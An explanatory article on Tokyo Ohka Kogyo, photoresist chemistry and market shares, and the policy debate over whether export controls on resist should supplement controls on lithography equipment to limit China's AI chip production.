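# Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and the debate over photoresist as a chokepoint in AI chip supply

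## Photoresist, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and the making of AI chips

Photoresist, or resist, is a light-sensitive chemical that chipmakers coat onto a silicon wafer to print a circuit pattern on it. This printing process is called lithography, and advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems, go through it dozens of times. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), a chemical company based in Kawasaki, Japan, is one of a few firms, most of them Japanese, that make resist good enough for the newest chips.

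This concentration has made photoresist part of a debate about AI policy. Compute governance means shaping who can develop AI, and how, through access to advanced chips and the means of making them. Its practitioners look for chokepoints, which are inputs that a country needs, cannot make itself and can buy only from a few suppliers able to withhold them. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, uses the term for the weakest parts of China's chip industry, including photoresist and lithography machines. Governments usually exploit a chokepoint through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending a good or technology abroad. Governments already control exports of the best lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Analysts disagree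 on whether they should also control exports of photoresist.

### How a fab prints one layer

A fab (a factory that makes chips) builds each chip as a stack of patterned layers. For a single layer the sequence runs roughly like this:

1. A deposition tool lays a thin film over the wafer. This film will become the new layer.
2. The wafer goes into the track, the machine that coats, bakes and develops resist. The track drops liquid resist on the centre of the wafer and spins it at high speed, which spreads the liquid into an even coat.
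3. The scanner projects light onto the resist by way of a photomask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The light changes the chemistry of the resist wherever it lands.
4. The wafer returns to the track, where a bake carries forward the reaction that the light started.
5. Still in the track, a liquid developer dissolves part of the resist. With a positive resist the exposed areas wash away; with a negative resist the exposed areas harden and stay.
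6. The remaining resist now works as a stencil. An etching tool cuts into the film wherever it lies bare, and the resist shields the rest.

The fab then strips off the resist, cleans and flattens the wafer, and begins the next layer. Khan and colleagues note that making one chip often takes more than 1,000 steps in all. The scanner is used in only one of the six steps above, while the resist is involved in five. A fab buys a scanner once and uses it for years, but it has to keep buying resist to run it.

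### What a resist contains, and why each kind of light needs its own

*Trends in High-End Photoresists* (Murashige, 2023), a study for Mizuho Bank, lists four main photoresist ingredients. A base polymer forms the film. A photo acid generator releases acid when exposed to light, and the acid breaks bonds in the polymer so that the developer can dissolve it. A solvent keeps the mixture liquid, and a sensitizer makes up for weak light. Chemists call these resists chemically amplified because each acid molecule can break many bonds during the bake, so a small amount of light is enough.

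The kind of light matters because it limits how small a feature the scanner can print. The Rayleigh equation gives the limit:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is the smallest feature that the optics can resolve, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture of the lens (how wide a cone of light it takes in), and k₁ is a factor that covers the rest of the process. Chipmakers have mostly lowered R by shortening λ, from 365 nanometres to 248, then 193, and then to the 13.5 nanometres of extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which entered practical use in 2019. The 193-nanometre method has lasted longer than its wavelength would suggest because ArF immersion raises NA by putting a layer of water between lens and wafer, and because fabs can lower k₁ by splitting one dense pattern across several exposures. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *統合レポート 2026* (2026), the company's integrated report to investors,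 assigns ArF resists to nodes (generations of chip manufacturing) from 130 down to 10 nanometres, and EUV resists to smaller nodes.

A fab cannot use an ArF resist in an EUV process, or an EUV resist in an ArF process. In an ArF resist, the acid generator absorbs the light directly. In an EUV resist, as Murashige explains, the photon first knocks an electron out of the polymer. The electron carries off the photon's energy minus the energy needed to free it, collides repeatedly with its surroundings, and sets off an acid generator only after it has slowed down. The acid therefore appears some distance from where the light landed, which blurs the pattern. EUV exposure also delivers fewer photons for the same dose of energy. A photon's energy rises as its wavelength shrinks, so an EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of an ArF photon, and the same dose contains about a fourteenth as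 many photons. In ArF immersion, the resist has to sit under water during exposure without leaking its ingredients.

Resist makers judge their products on resolution, roughness (how ragged the printed lines are) and sensitivity (how little light the resist needs). Improving one tends to worsen another. Higher sensitivity is worth money because it lets a very expensive scanner process more wafers. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's *Message From CEO* names higher sensitivity and fewer defects as the two things that win orders for its EUV resists.

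The chemistry is not settled, so today's suppliers may not keep their hold on the market. Some newer resists bind the acid generator to the polymer. Others replace much of the usual chemistry with metal oxides, which absorb EUV light better. The American firm Inpria led in liquid metal oxide resists until the Japanese company JSR bought it in 2021. Lam Research, an American equipment maker, has developed a dry version deposited from vapour. Murashige could not tell in 2023 which type would become the standard. TOK is hedging by investing in metal oxide and small-molecule resists, and in February 2026 it signed an EUV development partnership with Irresistible Materials, a British firm.

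### Qualification, and why imitation is slow

Before using a new resist in production, a fab has to qualify it, which means showing on its own machines that the resist prints the right pattern with few enough defects, batch after batch. The fab has already tuned its exposure dose, bakes and etching to its current resist. A different formula can disrupt any of these steps and ruin wafers.

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) describes its resists as made to order. Its staff fit each one to a customer's process through many rounds of adjustment, and the company has installed trial production lines equivalent to its customers' own. TOK is also working to remove PFAS, a group of persistent fluorine chemicals, from existing products. Kosuke Doi, the head of sales, says customers need to be able to switch without changing their process conditions much, so TOK tries to match the old product's performance exactly.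 If a trusted supplier has to take that much care to replace its own resist, an unfamiliar supplier would find it harder to replace.

Photoresist must also be extremely pure. TOK says contamination in its most advanced products is at or below one part per trillion. Murashige adds that uneven mixing of the ingredients makes it very difficult to keep quality within an acceptable margin over time, so a working laboratory sample is still far from being a product.

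In August 2019 the Taipei Times reported TOK's statement that a new resist takes up to two years to develop. That estimate applies to an experienced maker that already has suppliers and customers. A newcomer would need longer to catch up because it would have to acquire all of these as well. In the same article, Citigroup analyst Atsushi Ikeda said the experience Japanese suppliers had accumulated was "just too big for new players".

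Some of that experience belongs to the resist companies' suppliers. Murashige reports that for resists that bind the acid generator to the polymer, raw-material makers need a dedicated synthesis vessel for each ingredient to avoid contamination, and must produce more varieties in smaller amounts. An imitator would need suppliers willing to do this for an unproven customer. Being first also helps a firm keep its lead, since Doi says that TOK's products often become the baseline from which a customer develops its next generation.

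TOK has an interest in telling shareholders that nobody can copy it, which is a reason to treat its report with some caution. But the bank's analysis supports the same conclusion, and TOK admits to losing ground. Its president, Noriaki Taneichi, calls the rise of Chinese resist makers the biggest risk the company now faces and says they are steadily gaining share in g-line and i-line resists, the oldest types. How hard a resist is to copy depends largely on its type.

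### The company

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) began in 1936 as a research laboratory and became a joint-stock company in October 1940. It became known for purification. Its early products included potassium hydroxide for the batteries in miners' cap lamps and, later, a silicate for television tubes. Kodak developed photoresists in the United States in the 1950s, and TOK started work on its own in 1962. According to Murashige, it was the first Japanese manufacturer to do so. TOK dates its full-scale resist business to 1968 and Japan's first positive resist for semiconductors to 1972. An ArF resist followed in 2001 and an EUV resist in 2018, a year before EUV went into full mass production.

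Tokyo Ohka Kogyo now sells resists for every wavelength in use, the high-purity thinners and developers that fabs use with them, and materials for chip packaging. It supplies resists for making the graphics processors that do most AI computing, the stacked memory beside them, and the metal bumps that join the pieces. Its Japanese factories include those in Koriyama, Utsunomiya, Gotemba and Aso. Abroad, it manufactures in Oregon, Taiwan, South Korea and, since buying a small German firm in 2025, Berlin.

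Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's sales rose 17.9 percent in 2025 to 237.0 billion yen (about $1.6 billion), according to its *Consolidated Financial Results for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026), which cites steady growth in demand for products related to generative AI. The total doesn't show how large the resist business is, because 109.4 billion yen came from high-purity chemicals and the 124.7 billion yen from "electronic functional materials" includes packaging and display materials as well as resist.

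Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's largest customer is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI processors. TSMC accounted for 33.6 percent of sales in 2025, up from 30.4 percent the year before, according to the company's annual securities filing, *有価証券報告書* (2026). By region, Taiwan took 36.1 percent of sales, China 20.5, Japan 15.5, South Korea 12.9 and the United States 10.1. The figure for China covers all of Tokyo Ohka Kogyo's products, so it does not show how much advanced resist goes to Chinese fabs, but a broad ban on sales to China would cost the company significant revenue.

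### Who holds how much of the market

Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) competes in a small market, mainly with JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical, all Japanese. TOK, using figures from the industry association SEMI, puts world sales of semiconductor resist at $3.08 billion in 2025, about 0.4 percent of the $796 billion in chip sales that year.

Sources on the photoresist market often cite a figure of about 90 percent, but they apply it to different things. CSET put Japan's share of photoresist at 90 percent in 2021. In October 2019, The Japan Times attributed roughly 90 percent of EUV resist alone to three firms, TOK, JSR and Shin-Etsu. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, has since repeated about 90 percent for the same three. TrendForce's *Japan Ramps Up Photoresist Investment for 2nm Chips* (2025), citing the newspaper Nikkei, puts Japanese makers' combined share of the whole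 resist market at about 91 percent.

| Estimate | Whose share | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | Japan: 90% | All resist | Company headquarters |
| The Japan Times, 2019 | TOK, JSR, Shin-Etsu: roughly 90% | EUV resist | Volume or value not stated |
| TrendForce, 2025 | All Japanese makers: about 91% | All resist | Volume or value not stated |
| Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, for 2025 | TOK: 26.1% | All semiconductor resist | Volume or value not stated |
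| Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, for 2025 | TOK: 29.3% (first) | EUV resist | Shipment volume |
| Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, for 2025 | TOK: 14.4% (fourth) | ArF resist | Shipment volume |
| Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, for 2025 | TOK: 33.3% (first) | KrF resist (248 nm) | Shipment volume |
| Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, for 2025 | TOK: 25.3% (first) | g-line and i-line resist | Shipment volume |

A litre of EUV resist costs far more than a litre of i-line resist, so a firm strong in old products has a larger market share by volume than by value. Khan and colleagues assign market shares by where a company has its headquarters, so they count resist from TOK's Oregon plant as Japanese even though it doesn't ship from Japan. Japan's share by headquarters therefore overstates how much resist leaves the country, and a Japanese rule that covered only shipments from Japan would miss some of the resist counted in that share.

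The estimates are also not fully consistent. If TOK leads in EUV resist with 29.3 percent, neither JSR nor Shin-Etsu can have more than that, so the three together hold at most 87.9 percent. In that case, "about 90 percent" is an upper limit by volume, and the true figure for 2025 may be much lower. The older claim could have been right for 2019, when EUV production had barely started and the Taipei Times named the same three companies as the only suppliers.

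TOK alone is not a chokepoint by any of these measures. It has about a quarter of the whole market and less than a third of EUV resist, and it ranks fourth in ArF, the type that a country without EUV scanners would need most for its advanced chips. If TOK alone stopped selling, its customers would turn to its Japanese rivals, though qualifying the replacements would take time and money. Japanese suppliers hold the 90 percent share as a group, so only the Japanese government or several competitors acting together could use it as leverage.

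## The case for controlling photoresist

Japan's resist makers have leverage only as a group, and Khan (2021) argued in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* that governments should use that leverage. CSET published this policy brief alongside the supply-chain survey by Khan and colleagues. The brief covers everything from design software to finished chips. Photoresist appears in only a few passages, which are hard to understand without the larger argument.

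### From AI chips back to resist

Khan begins by listing technologies that depend on advanced chips, including AI, cryptography, hypersonic weapons and nuclear weapons. Older chips can often do the same work at a higher price. Khan estimates that a country without access to nodes of 28 nanometres and below would pay about 13 times as much for computing as one with 5-nanometre chips, or five times as much if the cutoff were 16 nanometres.

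The next premise is that China cannot make advanced chips without foreign inputs. Khan put Chinese chip subsidies at $15 billion a year and found that 65 percent of an initial $12.7 billion had gone to fabs, 17 percent to chip designers, and only 8 percent to equipment and materials. So even if the new fabs succeeded, they would probably run on foreign machines and chemicals. This premise is the most likely to stop being true, because the Chinese government can redirect its subsidies.

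Khan relies on the companion survey for the claim that the United States and its allies control those inputs. Khan and colleagues divided the supply chain into segments, estimated each country's share of each one, and rated each country's abilities from high down to minimal or none. They rated China low in photoresist. Chinese firms held under 5 percent of a $3.3 billion market, which Khan and colleagues attribute to a lack of experience, know-how and production technology, and to limited access to some raw materials. The survey's table of key firms lists Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) and its Japanese rivals, as well as Dongjin of South Korea and DuPont of the United States. The survey's conclusions about photoresist are about these suppliers as a group.

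If the premises hold, withholding the inputs keeps China importing its advanced chips, and the exporting countries can attach conditions to the sales. Khan recommended broadly permitting chip exports for peaceful commercial use while refusing the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators. A second aim was to keep advanced fabs in allied countries, so that those countries would not come to depend on China.

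A boxed section of the brief applies this reasoning to AI. Exporters would first report who was buying AI chips, which types and how many. Governments could then restrict sales to anyone developing AI for military use, or developing it so unsafely or unethically that it might start a race to the bottom on safety. The rules would cover server-grade chips used to train advanced AI systems, typically made at 16 nanometres or below, but not smartphone chips or ordinary central processors. Khan also wanted cloud companies to vet large purchases of computing power, because a buyer who cannot import chips can rent them. In one example from the notes, a foreign government assembles a large AI project to find software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks, and the United States and its allies could withhold the chips it needs while building their own AI defences.

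Photoresist plays an indirect part in this plan. Restricting it makes it harder for China to build a second source of AI chips, which no exporter would have to report, but does not affect shipments of finished processors.

### What Khan recommends for resist

Khan is firmer about controlling resist in the summary than in the body of the brief. In the summary, Khan writes that the United States and its allies should control advanced resist "with presumptive denial of licenses", meaning that officials would refuse applications unless there was a good reason to grant them. In the list of options, the producing countries "should control" photomasks, but the United States, Japan and South Korea "can expand controls on photoresists". In the fuller discussion, Khan writes that they "could" do so, and treats resist controls as a fairly optional supplement to controls on equipment.

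An appendix lists EUV and ArF immersion resist as chokepoints, and names Japan, the United States and South Korea as the smallest group of countries that could control them. In January 2021 only EUV resist was already controlled. That control had little effect on Chinese fabs, because the Dutch government had let ASML's licence to ship EUV scanners to China lapse in 2019, and a fab without an EUV scanner has no use for EUV resist. Adding ArF immersion resist would matter more, because Chinese fabs were using it every day.

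Khan attached conditions to all the proposed controls. Every producing country should take part, and governments should restrict only what China cannot make for itself. When the United States acted alone in controlling satellite exports, foreign firms began making satellites for the customers that American firms could no longer serve. Fabs in China that belong to American or allied companies could keep receiving supplies if they followed the rules on chip sales.

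Khan expected suppliers to lose little in the long run. World demand for chips would stay the same, so fabs elsewhere would expand and buy the materials that Chinese fabs no longer could. Until then, the brief proposes research funding to match the suppliers' lost gross margin (sales minus the direct cost of the goods). Khan put that loss at $6.3 billion over two years for equipment makers, assuming a cutoff at 28 nanometres.

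The brief gives no such figure for resist, but a rough estimate is possible. China had about 20 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2020. If its fabs bought resist in proportion, they spent about $660 million a year, so two years of those sales would come to $1.3 billion before subtracting costs. Compensating resist makers would therefore cost little by the chip industry's standards, though the loss would fall on much smaller companies.

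Khan also argued that officials could easily identify which resists to restrict, because each type is used in one lithography process, and each process serves a range of nodes. This works well for EUV, but ArF immersion covers a much wider range, from about 45 nanometres down to 7. A rule based on resist type would therefore affect fabs making ordinary 40-nanometre chips as well as those making AI processors. To spare the fabs making ordinary chips, officials would have to license resist by customer.

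Resist licensed for one customer could be diverted to another. Khan thought this risk was low for chipmaking machines, which are room-sized, fragile and usually need the seller's help to install. A container of resist is far easier to move, and exempt foreign-owned fabs inside China would still receive it. Qualification offers some protection, since a resist fitted to one fab's process may print badly in another's. But a fab with no legal supply would have good reason to try it anyway.

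### Why a consumable differs from a machine

Adding photoresist controls to a scanner ban could shrink a country's existing chipmaking capacity much sooner than the ban alone. A scanner ban stops a country from adding capacity, but the scanners it already owns keep working. Khan thought they might eventually fail without foreign repairs, but called that outcome more speculative and expected it to take years. Photoresist is a consumable "requiring continual replenishment, like ink cartridges for a printer". Khan supports the comparison with a single case, Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports to South Korea.

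How soon output would fall depends on how much resist a fab has in store, how fast it uses it, and how long the resist keeps. If the whole stock is fresh on the day of the ban, then:

months of output = the smaller of S / u and L

Here S is the stock in litres, u is monthly use, and L is shelf life in months. Suppose a fab uses 1,000 litres of ArF immersion resist a month at full production. All the numbers below are invented for illustration, including the shelf lives, which are not taken from any real product.

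| Stock | Assumed shelf life | Production rate | Output lasts | Resist that expires unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 litres | 6 months | Full | 4 months | None |
| 12,000 litres | 6 months | Full | 6 months | 6,000 litres |
| 12,000 litres | 12 months | Full | 12 months | None |
| 4,000 litres | 6 months | Half | 6 months | 1,000 litres |

If scanners were banned on the same day, the fab would still be at full production at the end of each of these periods.

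Stockpiling helps only up to the shelf life, as the second row shows. Rationing can even reduce total output. In the last row, the fab halves production to stretch its stock, but some of the resist expires before it can be used, so the fab makes the equivalent of three months' full output instead of four. A fab also needs different resists for different layers of a chip, so its production is limited by whichever essential resist runs out first.

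A photoresist ban would do less damage if a fab had advance warning or any replacement supply, whether domestic or smuggled. Warning would give the fab time to buy more, and Khan noted that Chinese fabs were already stockpiling equipment in 2021. If the hypothetical fab could find 300 usable litres a month, its output would level off at 30 percent of capacity instead of falling to zero. A government considering a ban would need to know the real stocks, shelf lives and substitutes, which the printer-ink comparison leaves out.

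The argument has nonetheless become more relevant since Khan made it. In early 2020, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, earned only 1.3 percent of its revenue from 14-nanometre chips and 6.5 percent from 28-nanometre chips, so it had little advanced capacity for a resist ban to reduce. SMIC has since made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones, reportedly with the older ArF immersion scanners, as Lin describes in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*. A ban on new scanners does not stop that production.

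Resist controls could also limit the damage if China learned to build its own lithography machines. Khan worried that if allies restricted only those machines, China would concentrate its subsidies on building them, and a surprise success would let it import everything else it needed. Khan was arguing for controls on other chipmaking tools as well, but the argument applies equally to resist, because a Chinese EUV scanner would need EUV resist, first for testing and then for production.

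Khan also claimed that even a temporary ban might do lasting damage, because China could balk at the cost of restarting closed fabs. Khan's example was the American F-22 fighter. Its production ended in 2011, and by 2017 restarting it would have cost $10 billion. The comparison seems weak for photoresist, because a fab that stops for lack of chemicals still has its machines, and its owner has a strong reason to keep them ready.

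### How resist scores on Khan's own test

An endnote in the brief lists four marks of a robust chokepoint. The item should be tangible and hard to steal or copy. It should be expensive. Making it should require tacit know-how, which people learn through practice and cannot simply write down. It should have few suppliers, especially where high capital costs or economies of scale keep newcomers out.

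Resist does best on know-how, since the purity, consistency and customer-specific adjustments it requires all take practice.

Photoresist is only partly protected against theft and copying. It is a physical product, but every sale gives the buyer a sample to analyse, and its recipe involves far less secret information than the design of a scanner. FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, describes cyberattacks in September 2025 in which Chinese state-aligned hackers targeted Taiwanese chipmakers' designs and equipment blueprints. A thief with a resist recipe would still lack the practice needed to make the newest resists.

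Photoresist supply is more concentrated by country than by company. Three countries could together control advanced resist, and Japan dominates. But the survey by Khan and colleagues names nine key firms outside China, while only ASML makes EUV scanners. Resist makers also seem to be protected more by their experience than by the cost of their factories, though the endnote stresses economic barriers such as capital costs.

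Resist clearly fails on expense. The $3.3 billion resist market was about a twentieth of the $66.4 billion market for fab equipment in the same survey. Khan does not explain why expense matters, but two plausible reasons are that a cheap input is easier to stockpile and that a determined government can more easily pay for a replacement. China's chip subsidies in a single year were more than four times global spending on resist. Although experience can't be bought directly, subsidies can keep a loss-making resist company in business while its chemists learn.

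In 2010, China briefly curbed exports of rare earths, a group of metals that chipmakers use. Japan responded by helping to finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and other countries also expanded production. China's share of world output fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018. Khan cites this to suggest that Chinese retaliation would backfire. A photoresist ban could also backfire, by giving Chinese fabs a reason to support local suppliers that they would otherwise ignore. Still, China produced most of the world's rare earths eight years after the curbs, so a supplier's leverage can last for years even as it weakens.

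### Who has taken up the idea

Prominent American proposals from 2025 and 2026 share much of Khan's reasoning but focus on machines. McGuire (2025), testifying to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November, defined the key inputs to restrict as chipmaking equipment and its subcomponents. In February 2026, John Moolenaar and Brian Mast, the chairmen of two House committees, asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce itself (Reuters, 2026). Advanced resist would also qualify as something China cannot produce itself, but it is neither equipment nor a subcomponent.

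*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, comes closer to the argument for controlling consumables, though it doesn't rely on a chemical. One of its three recommendations is to restrict ASML's servicing of the older scanners already in Chinese fabs. Like a resist ban, this would affect machines China already owns, though a scanner can presumably go longer without a technician than without resist. FDD does mention resist, naming Japanese firms as a key source of China's supply in a passage on the inputs that Chinese chipmakers still import.

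CSET's later public work doesn't emphasize resist either. Lin's article for the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project, names photomasks, tracks and maskless lithography tools as the lesser-known chokepoints in lithography. It mentions resist only as the material that tracks apply, even though two Japanese firms make all the tracks for advanced lithography and a similar argument about Japanese leverage would apply to both. In July 2025 the project updated the database behind the article. The announcement, *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, again singled out lithography tools as a critical constraint on China.

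The database, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, now uses 2024 figures for most inputs and older ones for the rest. It gives an input its highest concentration rating when companies from one country hold more than 75 percent of the market. A Japanese share of 90 percent would therefore get the same rating whether one company held it or five did.

Recent talk of withholding resist has come mostly from the dispute between Japan and China. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) relayed rumours in December that Tokyo had tightened exports after remarks by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi strained relations. An undated article, BCCCI's *China unfazed by Japan’s possible bans*, connects similar market speculation to a Chinese ban on exporting dual-use (civilian and military) goods to Japan. Neither article establishes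 that Japan changed its policy. A Japanese ban would differ from Khan's proposal, in which the producing countries act together and limit their controls to security and human rights.

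## The case for relying on equipment controls

The best-known advocates of equipment controls leave out photoresist without arguing against controlling it, so the case for doing without photoresist controls has to come from their reasons for choosing equipment.

### Why scanners come first

In *Protecting the Foundation*, written testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) calls chipmaking equipment the most decisive leverage the United States has in its technology competition with China. Equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and five companies (three American, one Dutch and one Japanese) hold 80 to 85 percent of the market.

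Lithography equipment is even more concentrated than photoresist supply. In their report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres describe chipmaking as a network of hundreds of suppliers, including makers of chemicals and materials, and call lithography its most concentrated point. ASML ships every EUV scanner and 90 percent of ArF immersion scanners, while TOK, the largest supplier of EUV resist, has less than a third of that market.

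Broader accounts have a similar emphasis. Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), a history of the industry, describes at length how ASML became the only maker of EUV scanners. Its introduction mentions Japanese materials as the wafers and gases that a Taiwanese fab buys. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), a widely cited paper by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can steer AI through computing power because officials can detect it, count it and deny it to particular users, and because a few companies dominate its supply. Its main examples of those companies are Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

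Sastry and colleagues were writing about chips, but their four reasons also apply better to scanners than to resist. An inspector can count the scanners in a fab, whereas resist arrives as a liquid and most of it soon leaves as waste.

| | Scanners | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | ASML alone for EUV; ASML and Japanese makers for ArF immersion | Several Japanese firms, plus others in the United States and South Korea |
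| A typical sale | One machine; an EUV scanner costs $150 million or more and fills three Boeing 747s | Repeat orders of a liquid in containers |
| Seller's role afterwards | Maintenance and parts for years | Adjusting the resist to the fab's process |
| Effect of a ban on a working fab | Gradual, if the maker also stops servicing | Output falls when usable stocks run out |

Scanners also seem harder to copy. McGuire describes an EUV scanner as a machine of more than 100,000 parts that fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. Its mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be under two centimetres high. ASML needed about ten years to get from its first EUV sale to mass production. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 3.2 percent of the world equipment market and 14 percent of China's, and McGuire estimates that a fab using only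 Chinese machines could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nanometres.

Photoresist also takes long practice to make well, but a chemist can change a formula and test it on a working production line. A firm developing a scanner has to get the light source, optics and moving stages to work together before it can print anything useful.

A lithography-only policy is also simple to run. Khan, who lists it as option 1A, points out that a fab without the scanner for a given node has no reason to buy the other machines for that production line, so officials can skip much of the licensing. By the same reasoning, a resist ban adds almost nothing where a scanner ban works.

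### What the machine controls have achieved

McGuire credits equipment controls with widening the gap between China and the leading chipmakers. In 2019 China's best process for logic chips, the kind that do the computing, was two generations behind the leaders. By November 2025 it was three behind, and China still could not mass-produce chips more advanced than 7 nanometres. Its best AI chips had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American ones, and company roadmaps implied that Huawei's best chip would have 4 percent of the power of Nvidia's by the end of 2027.

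These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the equipment controls, since American restrictions on chip sales and the speed of Nvidia's progress also affect the gap. The ceiling at 7 nanometres is better evidence, because it is roughly the limit expected for a fab without EUV scanners.

The controls were slow to cover immersion scanners. In January 2023 officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan met in Washington and informally agreed to restrict some lithography tools, but they never published the terms. Japan then added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list, with effect from July 2023. The Dutch government began requiring licences for advanced immersion scanners, but did not extend the requirement to further models until September 2024. Fedasiuk and Torres say the delay gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile. China bought roughly 90 immersion scanners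 from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The 2024 purchases made up about 70 percent of ASML's immersion sales.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of what those 90 machines could do. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour and never stops makes about 2.4 million passes a year. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, of which about a dozen need two to four exposures each when the fab has no EUV scanner. That comes to somewhere between 92 and 116 passes per wafer:

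90 × 2.4 million ÷ 116 ≈ 1.9 million wafers a year

With 92 passes, the figure is about 2.3 million. Both figures are upper limits, because real scanners stop for maintenance and fabs have other bottlenecks. Many of the chips would also be faulty. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 percent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. But Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies (the pieces cut from a wafer), and one wafer holds dozens of them. The scanners China already owns could plausibly meet that target.

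Each extra exposure normally requires a fresh coat of resist, so Chinese fabs that use multiple exposures to get around the EUV ban need more resist per wafer. This helps the case for resist controls, and advocates of machine controls don't address it.

### Servicing as a substitute for a consumable

Supporters of equipment controls propose ending maintenance of the machines already installed in China. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site in China. American toolmakers are already barred from advanced Chinese fabs, but Dutch and Japanese ones mostly are not. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its immersion scanners running without ASML, and that ending allied service would degrade its existing 7-nanometre production. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS,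 2026) also reports that experts expect China would struggle without this service.

If supporters of equipment controls are right, governments could reduce existing chipmaking capacity without restricting photoresist. Scanners also use consumables, such as the lasers that produce their light, so equipment and photoresist controls differ partly in how soon they would take effect.

The best precedent is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip company that had just built a $6 billion plant when the United States restricted sales to it in 2018. Khan (2020) recounts in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* that staff from the American toolmaker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement. Engineers from two other American firms and from ASML soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. But Jinhua was still installing its machines, and the order cut off American materials as well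 as equipment. SMIC, by contrast, has run immersion scanners for years and has had time to train people and collect parts.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis of a bill before Congress, gives reasons to expect a weaker effect. ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron hire many of their service engineers locally, and those engineers could keep fixing the same machines for a new employer. Unauthorised vendors already sell copied parts, and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply replacement light sources. ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop suddenly, but suggests that losing the use of ASML's machines might end advanced chipmaking in China for some years. Nobody has tried a full service ban on an established Chinese fab, so these forecasts rest on judgement.

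Smuggling is another possible weakness. Khan found no precedent for diverting chipmaking machines within China, but the CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviet Union had spent $2 billion since the early 1970s on more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, enough for 24 fabs. Khan treats the Soviet case as one of weak enforcement, since the CIA also thought that losing Western technology would have set Soviet chipmaking back by another decade. Today's scanners are bigger and depend more on their maker. Fedasiuk and Torres still see a real risk that China could buy restricted components through other countries and assemble them at home.

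### The insurance argument

Khan's main objection to relying on lithography controls was that China might make a breakthrough in scanners. In 2021 the state-backed firm Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was planning a 28-nanometre immersion scanner, which Khan expected to process less than a third as many wafers as the leading machines. SMIC has since tested a Chinese-made immersion tool, and Fedasiuk and Torres report attempts to use it for 7-nanometre chips. A subsidised fab may accept a slow scanner that would seriously handicap a commercial one.

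Khan's option 1C therefore extends controls to all the chipmaking tools that China cannot make, and option 2 adds materials on top. The logic is easiest to see with a little arithmetic. Suppose that China has a 30 percent chance of developing a good enough scanner within ten years and a 50 percent chance of developing a good enough resist. These numbers are invented, and they treat the two efforts as independent:

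- If allies control only scanners, China needs one breakthrough, and its chance is 30 percent.
- If allies control both, China needs two breakthroughs, and its chance is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15 percent.

Adding resist helps even if the ban makes Chinese chemists try harder. If they have a 90 percent chance of succeeding in resist, their combined chance is 27 percent, still below 30. But that benefit is very small, and the allies have paid for it with lost sales.

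Supporters of equipment controls can reasonably reply that a photoresist ban can serve as insurance without being imposed today. If the allies keep selling resist, Chinese fabs have less reason to help local suppliers improve, and the allies can still cut off sales if a Chinese scanner turns out to work. Waiting is risky because Chinese resist makers may catch up anyway, but a ban now would use up the leverage before anyone needs it.

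Khan also gave a diplomatic reason for broad controls. The United States makes no advanced scanners, so under a lithography-only policy the Netherlands and Japan would give up sales while American firms kept more of theirs. Washington would put some "skin in the game" by restricting American tools too. Resist controls would do little to spread the losses more evenly, because Japanese firms would bear most of them.

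### Which resists need a licence today

Both the United States and Japan require a licence to export EUV resist to China. Neither country lists ArF immersion resist as needing one, but American rules still require a licence when the Chinese buyer is an advanced fab or a blacklisted company.

The difference comes from a wavelength limit. Forty-two countries, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that agrees on a list of sensitive goods. The members then write its entries into their own rules. Resist is entry 3.C.2 on the Wassenaar list and 3C002 on the American one. According to Base's *ECCN 3C002*, an online copy of the American entry, it covers two groups of resists for light-based lithography:

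- positive resists for wavelengths below 193 nanometres and down to 15
- all resists for wavelengths below 15 nanometres and above 1

EUV resists fall in the second group, while ArF resists, at exactly 193 nanometres, fall just outside the first. A separate American entry, reproduced in Base's *ECCN 3C992*, covers positive resists from 370 to 193 nanometres. It applies only anti-terrorism controls, which do not by themselves require a licence for China.

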